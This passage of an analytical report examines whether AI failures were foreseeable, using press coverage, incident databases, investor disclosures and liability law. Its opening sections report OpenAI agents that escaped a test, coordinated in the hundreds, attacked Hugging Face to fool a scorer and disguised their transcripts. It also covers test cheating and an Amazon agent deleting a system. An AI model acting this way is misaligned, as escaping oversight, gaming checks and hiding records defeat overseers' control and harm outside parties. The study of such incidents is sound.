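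Mowshowitz's claim that the event was "exactly what has been predicted" sits awkwardly with the reaction of Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher and one of the three people who investigated the agents at OpenAI. She wrote a list, which Mowshowitz recommends to his readers, of five things she had badly misjudged when the investigation began:

1. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had created several others. About 1,200 separate agents had found ways to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
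2. She had read that agents left notes for one another and suspected that reporters had garbled something. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.
3. She had thought the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. They already knew how to produce the answers, and mostly attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.
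4. Agents had risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.
5. Agents had tried hard to disguise the records of what they did. About 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful disguises.

Cotra formed her expectations in late July, after OpenAI had disclosed the break-in, rather than before it happened. Her list of surprises therefore partly measures how little OpenAI revealed in its first account. But the timing also makes some of the surprises more significant. Cotra, an expert, already knew that OpenAI's models had escaped and attacked another company, and she still did not guess that hundreds of them had cooperated. Someone in June who did not know about the escape would have found that even harder to guess.

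Her second surprise again shows that the classification depends on whose knowledge we mean. An OpenAI team had seen the message board in late May, two months before an outside expert took reports of it for a misunderstanding. The board's existence was therefore not a surprise to everyone, though its size may have been.

Mowshowitz seems to be judging the general pattern, in which agents cooperate with copies of themselves, gather access they don't need for their own tasks, and undermine the people checking them. Safety researchers had discussed all of this for years. But he also writes that the match was closer than he had even considered, and that readers would have dismissed the same events as "too on the nose" in a story. Those readers evidently had not thought such events likely, and even someone who had imagined them in detail could be surprised when they happened.

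### What the outside investigation covered

METR and Redwood Research published their 91-page report on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. Their investigators could not determine whether OpenAI had missed any warnings.

OpenAI set the investigation's dates as June 26 to July 13, according to Greenblatt. The late May observation therefore fell outside its scope. The June 27 alert and the July 5 incident fell within those dates, but the investigators had agreed to study the agents rather than OpenAI's response, and nearly all their transcripts were from after those two events. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

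This division affected how foreseeable the incident looks in each report. The investigators examined the agents in the week of the attack, the most startling part of the event, so someone who reads only their report may well conclude that nobody could have imagined it. The evidence about what employees knew comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer, and from emails that reached a newspaper. No independent investigator has published a finding on why the on-call staff let the test continue or whom the team told in late May.

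The investigation's limited scope has an innocent explanation. OpenAI had asked the investigators to assess how its models behaved, and they had planned to spend only two days on site. When they reported gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. Before the report appeared, the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that METR had explicitly said this would not be a root-cause investigation.

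The investigators also wrote that they were aware a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. This concern influenced some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and they state that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They think the arrangement set an excellent precedent. It probably did for the study of AI models, but examining how a company handled its warnings would require access to the staff's messages and alerts from before the incident.

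OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it detected and responded to the missed signs. Its summary lists weaknesses in the company's handling of early warnings among the causes of the incident, a franker admission than most developers have made. Mowshowitz nevertheless found a "distinct lack of self-reflection" in the technical report, especially about how the company makes decisions. The complaint seems fair, because OpenAI describes what the agents did hour by hour but spends only one sentence on the decision to let the June test continue.

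### Kind, scale, coordination and timing

This kind of failure was foreseeable, and people had foreseen it. By late May, METR had reported that agents with hard tasks break out of sandboxes and exceed their permissions, and OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission. Attacking an outside company was a small further step for agents that were taking a hacking test and had found a way onto the internet. "Unprecedented" honestly described the public record in July, but it does not show that the event was hard to anticipate.

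Nobody appears to have foreseen the scale. None of the earlier documents suggested that 1,200 agents would communicate or that 700 would join one attack. OpenAI could perhaps have predicted how many agents would try to cheat. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that in July, AISI found that all five leading models it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, in 8 to 14% of cases. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. At the lowest of those rates, 20,000 agents would make 1,600 attempts. AISI's figures may have come out too late to help, and its tests were different. Still, the figures suggest that a large number of cheating agents should not have been a shock, though they gave no indication that so many would join the same effort.

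Coordination between AI systems is best classified as "known to some, but not to those who decided". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had included it in their list, and OpenAI employees had seen it twice before the leaders responsible for the July 5 response failed to grasp what it meant. Its later forms, in which agents assigned one another work and made sacrifices for the group, surprised even a specialist. OpenAI learned only afterward, by going back through old records, that unauthorized communication had been increasing during the training of one of the models.

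Nobody predicted that the break-in would happen in the second week of July. Among outsiders, METR came closest with "coming months". The break-in gradually became easier for OpenAI to predict. After June 27, the company had reason to expect more trouble if it left the test running. After July 5, it knew that agents had taken over one of its services, and it restarted the tests two days later without finding out why. It would still have been hard to guess that the agents would target Hugging Face, but by then OpenAI should not have been surprised that they tried again.

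## How the press and incident databases describe AI failures

Most people, including most editors of incident databases, learn about AI failures from the news rather than from reports like those on the Hugging Face break-in. A reporter has to decide which facts to put first and which causes to mention. This selection, called framing, suggests to readers who is responsible and what somebody should do. Two reporters can frame the same failure differently without either getting a fact wrong.

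On February 20, 2026, Reuters published at least two versions of a story about an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The version in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, begins with outages "stemming from errors involving its own AI tools". Another begins with a spokesperson's statement that the outage affected a cost-management feature. Someone who read only the first sentence would blame AI after reading the Standard version, but might not see why the outage was newsworthy after reading the other.

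Background can also change whom readers blame. If a reporter describes only an engineer using an AI tool on a single day, readers can blame only the engineer or the tool. If the reporter adds that managers were pushing staff to use the tool, readers may blame the managers, who had much longer to think about the risk.

Few researchers seem to have analyzed whether news coverage presents AI failures as foreseeable, so we can't say how often reporters do this or whether they are usually right. A single case can still show how a company and a newspaper describe much the same facts differently.

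### Amazon and the Kiro outage

The dispute over the AWS outage began with the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published in February 2026. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that in mid-December 2025, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change an AWS system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption to a tool that customers use to track their costs. A senior AWS employee said there had been at least two such outages in recent months and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

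In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls". The company said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it.

The two sides agree on most of the facts. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved and says the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees told the Financial Times that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which customers use.

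A user error can be foreseeable, so Amazon's explanation doesn't contradict the employee's and may even support it. Amazon says the same problem could occur with any developer tool or a manual change, which would make it a familiar kind of failure. The usual rule requiring a second approval is stronger evidence that the failure was foreseeable. Amazon already knew that one person might make a damaging change, but it didn't apply the rule when an agent acted on an engineer's behalf.

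The employee's remark alone is weaker evidence of foresight, because the employee spoke anonymously about two months after the outage and the Financial Times did not cite a warning from before it. An earlier outage, which employees linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer, could have served as a warning. But an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that that outage had happened elsewhere in Amazon. If so, the people at AWS who decided what Kiro could do may not have known about it.

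Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence" and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. If AI tools make half of all changes to Amazon's systems, we would expect them to be involved in about half of the outages that changes cause, even if they were no riskier than people. If they make 5% of the changes, two outages in a few months would look worse, depending on how many other outages there were. Amazon's rebuttal gave neither the share of changes made by AI tools nor the number of other outages. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but we don't know whether a person would have done so.

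A similar dispute followed in March over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal briefing note that listed new uses of generative AI among the contributing factors, because safeguards for them were "not yet fully established". The original document also cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

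In a second rebuttal, Amazon said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions, that only one of these incidents had involved AI tools, and that none had involved AI-written code. In the one that involved AI tools, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

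The reference to AI may have been deleted because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing. The note came about three months after the Kiro outage, so it can't count as a warning of that outage. It would count as a warning of any similar outage after March, since by then somebody at Amazon had written that the safeguards were incomplete.

The Financial Times also reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and was closely tracking whether they did. Readers who know this may hold management partly responsible, whereas the phrase "user error" attributes the failure to the engineer. However, the target does not show that the engineer felt pressured to use Kiro that day.

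The Kiro outage probably became international news because AI was involved. It was much less serious than the 15-hour AWS outage of October 2025, which took ChatGPT and other services offline. If an engineer had deleted the same environment by hand, few people outside Amazon would have heard about it. A database that relies on the news will tend to include outages like Kiro's and miss similar ones that people caused without AI.

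### What the databases record about causes

Three public databases collect AI failures across many companies, and Sidhu and colleagues compare their definitions. The AI Incident Database accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository covers sudden events that become public and cause or could cause harm. The OECD's monitor counts an event as an incident only if harm has occurred, and labels credible dangers as hazards.

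The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes because its designers expected reasonable people to classify the same incident differently. One scheme records the AI system's goal, the technology, and the technical cause of the failure, and marks that cause as "known" or "potential". Another, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the act was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. Editors have not applied any scheme to the whole database, and none of the schemes has a field for earlier warnings or for whether anyone could have foreseen the failure.

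The OECD's monitor uses software to sort the news, and the software can make mistakes. The summary in its entry *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* describes how OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into outside companies' systems. But the AI-generated explanation below it classifies the event as a hazard because "no realized harm or incident is described". The software seems to have based this label on an article about future dangers. The entry has fields for the industry, the people affected, the type of harm and the AI system's task, but none for what went wrong or what anyone knew beforehand.

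Researchers who use the databases have to add their own causal categories. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. Harm was linked more often to misuse and to failures in how organizations deployed and governed AI systems than to defects in the models. Deployment failures are relevant to foresight because somebody usually chooses where to deploy a system and can ask beforehand what might go wrong, but the study did not record whether anybody had asked.

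Jiao and colleagues assigned each incident one main failure, the one closest to the harm. At a high school near Baltimore in 2025, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. They classified this as a reliability failure. They noted that nobody had confirmed the alert before the armed response, but did not count this as a separate failure. Someone interested in foreseeability would probably care more about the missing confirmation, because anyone planning the school's response could have expected some false alarms, even though nobody could have predicted the bag of chips.

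Two members of the team classified incidents independently. Their agreement on the type of failure was moderate, at 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions. Agreement about foreseeability would probably be lower, because judging it requires facts that news articles seldom contain.

To record foreseeability reliably, editors would need to specify whose foresight they were judging, on what date, from what information and at what level of detail. A useful entry would cite the earliest dated document that described this kind of failure and record who received it, whether it suggested a precaution, and what the recipient did. If no warning is listed, the entry should record whether anyone searched for one, because an empty field could otherwise look like evidence that the failure came without warning. At least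 two people should classify each case, preferably reading the earlier documents before they learn what happened.

Sidhu and colleagues recommend that investigators preserve records of a company's safeguards, the risks it assumed, and how its staff approved decisions or escalated concerns. Database editors rarely get these records, so the accurate classification for most entries would be "unknown".

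Incident databases could use their own collections to show whether the same kind of failure had already become public, which is a narrower question than whether the failure was foreseeable. The founder of the AI Incident Database argued that companies repeat mistakes because they have no "collective memory" of earlier ones. If editors linked each new entry to the earliest similar one, readers would know the date by which any developer could have learned about that kind of failure, though not whether a particular developer had.

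### Which failures get into a database

Somebody has to notice a failure, make it public and connect it to AI before it can enter a database. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned about recent incidents with AI agents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government testers. Mandatory reporting did not reveal these incidents, and California officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold in the state's law.

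Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that databases built from news overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and underrepresent harms that build up slowly or affect many people slightly. Such a database may therefore include a chatbot's insult to one user but omit years of slightly biased decisions.

Mengesha and colleagues explain that the number of recorded incidents depends on how likely people are to notice and report a failure, how much people use AI, and how often that use causes harm. Suppose a database records 100 failures one year and 200 the next. If AI use tripled and the chance of a failure being reported stayed the same, the rate of harm per use fell by a third. If use stayed the same but journalists became twice as likely to report each failure, the rate did not change.

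Mengesha and colleagues start with a precise question, such as how many conversations in a given year involved a chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. They then estimate use and harm separately, and label the trend "escalating" if harm per use is rising while use is steady or growing. If the evidence is too poor for even a rough estimate, they do not classify the trend.

Their own example shows how unreliable a simple count can be. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases because a few summarized warnings or company statements about many users. Counting entries suggests a sixfold rise and counting cases suggests at least a 5,000-fold one. Neither figure adjusts for growth in chatbot use.

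Even a perfect database of failures could not show how often warnings were not followed by a failure, because it would leave out false alarms, like the 198 in the earlier example. Adding near misses would help a little. To measure how well warnings predict failures, researchers would have to start from a list of AI launches rather than failures, find the warnings that preceded each launch, and check which launches went wrong.

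### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States must describe the most significant risks to their business in annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, even if nothing has gone wrong. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously? (2025)* notes that Fortune 500 companies devote an average of 13 pages to risk in recent reports, and that false or incomplete disclosures can lead to penalties.

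Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, examined whether companies mention failures after they happen. They matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, to 21 companies, and searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

| What the company told investors within a year | Incidents | Share |
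|---|---|---|
| It identified the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| It reported only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| It described a similar technology or harm in general terms | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general statements were often only loosely relevant. The company mentioned both the type of technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. Incidents that companies did report usually had financial or legal consequences, such as losses of about $304 million at Zillow, a real estate company, and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business.

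This silence does not necessarily mean that companies broke the law, because they have to report only what a reasonable investor would consider important. A chatbot's bad answer may seriously affect one user without much affecting Alphabet's revenue. Chincholikar and Chawla did not search company blogs or press releases, so a company could have apologized publicly and still count as silent. Alphabet and Meta accounted for more than half of the incidents, but excluding them hardly changed the result. Chincholikar and Chawla also read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents and found no disclosures they had missed.

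*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question of foresight by examining whether companies had warned of a risk before an incident. It covers 1,901 incidents from the three databases and 24 categories of risk. In 44.8% of cases, at least one company involved had already disclosed that category of risk. In half, none had disclosed it before the incident or in its next regular report. Companies reported only 1.7% of the incidents. Language models did most of the classification, though one of them agreed closely with a human on a sample. The study excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

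A warning in the right category may still be very general. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot made up answers in long conversations, the company had already warned in its latest report that "AI algorithms may be flawed." Allmendinger and colleagues treat this as a general match. In a sample of 94 incidents that companies had warned about, one model classified 46 of the warnings as specific to the type of system or use, 43 as general and five as irrelevant. Tesla's warnings were often specific. In February 2021, the company told investors that its vehicles had been in accidents that killed or injured people, and that it expected more.

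The timing also suggests that many warnings did not come from a company's own experience. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 times a company began disclosing a new category of AI risk. Only 6% came within a year after an incident of that kind at the same company. Of all 972, 94% came in 2023 or later, after ChatGPT's release had made AI a common topic. A company may have added a risk because it was widely discussed, without looking for it in its own products.

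A general warning can therefore help a company defend itself in two ways. The company can point investors who complain that it never mentioned the danger to the warning in its report, and say that it foresaw this kind of failure. It can also tell critics who say it ignored a known danger that the warning described no particular product or event. Both answers may be true, but "AI algorithms may be flawed" fails the test of specific content because it does not suggest a precaution.

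The problem gets worse if a company keeps writing that something "may" happen after it has happened. In January 2026, Meta told investors that its AI projects "may introduce additional risks and vulnerabilities". In April, hackers tricked its AI support assistant into giving them control of Instagram accounts. In its report on April 30, Meta changed "may introduce" to "have introduced" but did not mention the hack. We don't know whether the hack prompted the change. An investor could learn from the new wording that the risks exist, but not that anyone had lost an account.

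The SEC has settled charges against Facebook, Altaba (formerly Yahoo) and the publisher Pearson for presenting risks as hypothetical after they had occurred. Those cases involved data misuse and security breaches, not AI failures. US courts disagree about how far the principle behind them extends.

More specific warnings make it harder for a company to claim surprise. Tesla had disclosed the relevant category of risk before 93% of its incidents, compared with 41% for Meta. This is good evidence that Tesla foresaw accidents of this kind, but it doesn't show whether the company took adequate precautions.

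## How foreseeability decides blame and legal liability

Whether people blame anyone for a failure depends largely on whether they think somebody could have foreseen it. Mark Bovens and Paul 't Hart's *Understanding Policy Fiascoes* (1996) argues that a harmful event becomes a fiasco only if an influential part of the public believes that policymakers' avoidable failures helped cause it. People may see a dam bursting in an extraordinary storm as a misfortune, but the same flood becomes a scandal if they learn that an engineer had reported a crack.

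Annika Brändström and Sanneke Kuipers (2003) arrange these judgments in sequence. People ask whether the event was serious, then whether somebody could have foreseen and avoided it, then who was responsible. An organization can end the discussion early by persuading people that the event was not serious or that nobody could have foreseen and avoided it. Amazon addressed the first question when it said that no customer had inquired about the Kiro outage. OpenAI addressed the second when it called the Hugging Face break-in "unprecedented". People may mix the questions up, since anyone shocked by the damage will probably be quicker to think that somebody could have avoided it.

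Christopher Hood, in *The Blame Game* (2011), describes three ways officials and organizations avoid blame. They can manage how the public sees an event, arrange for somebody else to be responsible, or adopt rules and procedures that limit their exposure. The second and third have to be in place before anything goes wrong. An AI developer that hires an outside company to run its tests can later blame that company, and one whose terms of use forbid a dangerous use can later call that use a violation. Developers may have good reasons for both, such as the outside company's expertise, so a developer whose arrangements deflect blame didn't necessarily choose them for that purpose.

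### What a court asks about foresight

In a negligence case, the injured person generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it, and thereby caused the harm. Foreseeability can matter at each step. The reason, Rane explains in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, is that we would not want to punish people for consequences that nobody could have foreseen, but we do want everyone to think about the probable consequences of their actions. Rane quotes a 1931 article by the legal scholar Fowler Harper, who based foresight on "general experience" rather than the experience of particular individuals.

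Negligence law has standard answers to questions that writers of postmortems often leave open. Courts consider what a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated at the time of the conduct, given what the defendant knew or could have found out with reasonable effort. They usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. A company that should have expected some of its users to be in a mental health crisis probably can't escape liability by showing that nobody predicted one user's exact conversation. But lawyers can still argue about how broadly to define the kind of harm, and the result may depend on that definition.

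Product liability looks stricter, because the injured person may not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If one car leaves the factory with a badly welded part, the manufacturer is liable even if nobody could have known about that weld. But foreseeability matters when the complaint is about the design or the warnings. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design, or a better warning, would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks.

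Manufacturers also have to allow for some misuse. People stand on chairs, so a chair should not collapse when somebody does. Customer misuse is therefore a much better defense if the manufacturer could not have foreseen it.

It is less clear how these rules apply to a chatbot. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point out that the standard American summary of product liability law covers "tangible personal property". If a court decides that a chatbot is a service, the injured person may have to sue for negligence and prove carelessness.

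### The Hand formula

In 1947, an American court had to decide whether the owner of a barge should have kept an attendant on board. The barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the answer depended on the burden of the precaution, the probability that the barge would break away, and the size of the resulting loss. A precaution is owed if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the loss without it, and *L* the size of the loss.

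Suppose a precaution would cost $100,000 and would certainly prevent a loss of $10 million.

| Probability of the loss | Probability × loss | Does the company owe the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $50,000 | No |
| 1% | $100,000 | Break-even |
| 2% | $200,000 | Yes |

If an engineer reasonably estimated the probability at 0.5% before the accident, the company was right not to pay for the precaution. But if knowing that the accident happened leads jurors to put the earlier probability at 2%, they will find the company negligent, even though they agree with the engineer about the cost of the precaution and the size of the loss. Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, in which mock jurors judged a precaution after a flood, suggests that this kind of mistake is likely.

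It is harder to tell how often hindsight bias decides a real case. Most experiments on the bias use fairly high probabilities, such as the one-in-three chance of a British victory over the Gurkhas, and we can't assume that hindsight would quadruple a very small probability. The bias also changes the verdict only when the case is fairly close. If the true probability were 0.01%, the jurors would have to overestimate it more than a hundredfold to reach the wrong verdict. Judges also seldom give juries the formula, and usually ask them whether the defendant took reasonable care.

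Precautions seldom work perfectly. If this one would prevent only half the losses, the break-even probability rises to 2%. A company accused of doing nothing can therefore reasonably argue that the proposed precaution would not have helped much. In the Uber case, for example, a second operator might not have saved the woman's life.

A safeguard's cost and the harm it prevents should be measured over the same number of users, which is easy to get wrong with AI products. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of suffering a $10 million harm. The developer should expect ten such harms a year, or $100 million in losses. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year and prevents half of them is clearly worth having, since it costs five cents per user and prevents fifty cents of expected harm per user. But a lawyer could mistakenly compare the full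 $5 million with the expected loss for the one user in the case, which is $1.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025) alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence. The parents may still win under strict liability if they cannot prove that OpenAI was careless.

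In their lawsuit against OpenAI, Adam's family calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", not an "unforeseen edge case", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The family alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide.

In its November 2025 response, OpenAI argued that, to the extent that Adam's death had any cause, he had contributed to it by using ChatGPT in ways that were unauthorized, unintended, improper or "unforeseeable" (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT firm blames boy’s suicide on ‘misuse’ of its technology*). Defense lawyers tend to list every available argument at this stage because they may lose any they leave out, so the word "unforeseeable" may not reflect what anyone at OpenAI believed.

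"Unforeseeable" is the weakest word on OpenAI's list. OpenAI also pointed out that its terms of use prohibit asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm, so it must have considered that people might ask. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the company, the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. This may show that OpenAI took precautions, but it also shows that the company had expected such conversations. It is less clear whether OpenAI could have foreseen that its safeguards would fail over months of conversation with one user. The best evidence would be its test results from before the death.

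OpenAI's other main defense is that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. The company said that a full reading of the chats shows this, and that Adam told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts several years before he began using it. A jury could find for OpenAI on this ground even if it decided that the company should have foreseen the danger.

In February 2026, a San Francisco court ordered the coordination of twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The Raines had opposed this, and the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) put the cases on hold until a trial judge was assigned. By late July, there were about two dozen cases, and the families' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge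 maps path forward* (2026). The families were still in litigation in San Francisco on December 1, 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury has decided a case about foreseeable misuse of a driver-assistance system. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

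McGee admitted that he was wrong to be distracted, and Tesla argued that he was to blame. Blaming the driver had worked for Tesla before. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver who sued had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. But the people McGee hit had not chosen to use Autopilot.

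In June 2025, the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida let the main design claims go to trial. The court held that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective because drivers could switch it on where it was not designed to work, such as the two-lane road where McGee crashed. The jury also had to consider whether Tesla monitored drivers' attention well enough, according to WSHB, a law firm that described the case from the defense side.

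Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who testified for the plaintiffs, said that drivers were routinely ignoring Autopilot's warnings before this crash, according to Expert Witness Profiler's *Autopilot Misuse Went Unchecked by Tesla, Expert Claims* (2025). Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says* reported that Tesla was also not using geofencing, which would have blocked Autopilot on certain roads. If Cummings is right about the warnings, Tesla knew that drivers looked away and could have taken a precaution against that without predicting a dropped phone.

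In August 2025, the jury found the driver mainly responsible and put Tesla's share of the responsibility at 33%, according to Electrek. It ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company rather than compensate the victims. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

Both the user and the company can be to blame for an accident, though public arguments often treat it as one or the other. McGee's carelessness caused the crash, but the jury still held Tesla partly responsible because its car let a careless driver use Autopilot on that road.

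The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups asked the appeals court to overturn it, arguing that carmakers have no duty to adopt features that are not industry standard. Their argument is partly about hindsight, because after any crash an expert can name a feature that would have prevented it. The argument is weaker if the manufacturer already knew that its existing warnings were not working. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues separately that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punitive damages. An appeals court could agree and still leave the company liable for its share of the compensation.

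### The European rules

The European Union has written foreseeability into two laws that apply to AI. One of them, the AI Act, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of an AI system outside its intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behavior or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The definition is partly circular, because it explains foreseeable misuse by foreseeable behavior. But under it, a developer can't treat a use as unforeseeable merely because the instructions forbid it. Developers also have to consider how their systems might interact with other AI systems.

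The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Most general-purpose chatbots are not classed as high-risk. The Act's definition of such misuse has applied since February 2, 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers moved to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

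The second law is the new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but the manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Member states may exclude this defense in some circumstances.

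The test is what the most advanced accessible knowledge would have revealed, and the company's own knowledge is irrelevant. A chatbot developer that had never heard of Kazemi's free word filter could not use its ignorance as a defense, because the filter was public. Knowledge that becomes accessible after launch also counts for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for example through updates. If researchers publish a flaw six months after release, a developer that still updates the model can no longer rely on what people knew at release.

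The defense therefore comes close to requiring that literally nobody could have known, and few of the failures in earlier sections would qualify. Parts of the Aloha accident might have qualified, if Downer is right that the engineers' belief was reasonable and no better knowledge existed.

### The state cases against OpenAI

After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents. On October 14, eight states sued the company: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated their complaints and share the same lawyers but filed in separate state courts. Florida had already sued in June, so its original complaint could not have cited the break-in as evidence.

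The October suits are mostly about harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children. They mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not. The states also warn that agents could commit computer crimes, and cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident. Iowa adds a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

Calling the break-in unprecedented is a poor answer to an accusation of deception. In a negligence case, a company that could not have known about a danger has a good defense. But if it told parents that a product was safe without knowing whether this was true, its ignorance may make the statement more misleading. The states also rely on whistleblowers and others inside OpenAI who indicated that the company should have known about the dangers. Those warnings are relevant to whether OpenAI took enough care and to what it knew when it made its safety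 claims.

A federal inquiry raises the question of foresight more directly. According to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026), Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Sam Altman about a planned Senate subcommittee investigation. He asked 16 questions about the attack and called OpenAI's test and its reported failure to act on discovering the problem "reckless". Lawyers usually use that word to mean that somebody was aware of a serious risk and disregarded it, whereas in everyday speech it means "very careless". The most useful evidence of whether OpenAI was reckless in the legal sense would be the June 27 alert, the employees' emails to executives, and what the recipients thought when they read them.

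### Whether learning machines leave a gap in responsibility

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody is responsible. People are normally responsible for what a machine does if they know how it will behave and can control it. But in a passage that Mukherjee and Chang quote, Matthias wrote that when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither its maker nor its operator can predict, even in principle, what it will do. He concluded that holding them responsible would be unfair, and called the result a "responsibility gap". He did not think giving up such machines was realistic.

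Mukherjee and Chang think that AI agents widen the gap. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons. The user asked for something lawful, and the developer built a general tool with many harmless uses. The user and the developer can each say that someone else did the copying and that they did not foresee it.

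Miller and colleagues argued about Tay that a person who knows a machine is unpredictable has foreseen the main risk. Similarly, the law holds a tiger's owner liable when it bites, even though the owner cannot predict when that will happen. Rane adds that the creators of AI systems know to expect surprising behavior, but consumers don't, partly because the systems sound human and people assume they have human common sense. On this view, it is unfair to blame a user for failing to anticipate behavior that surprises even specialists.

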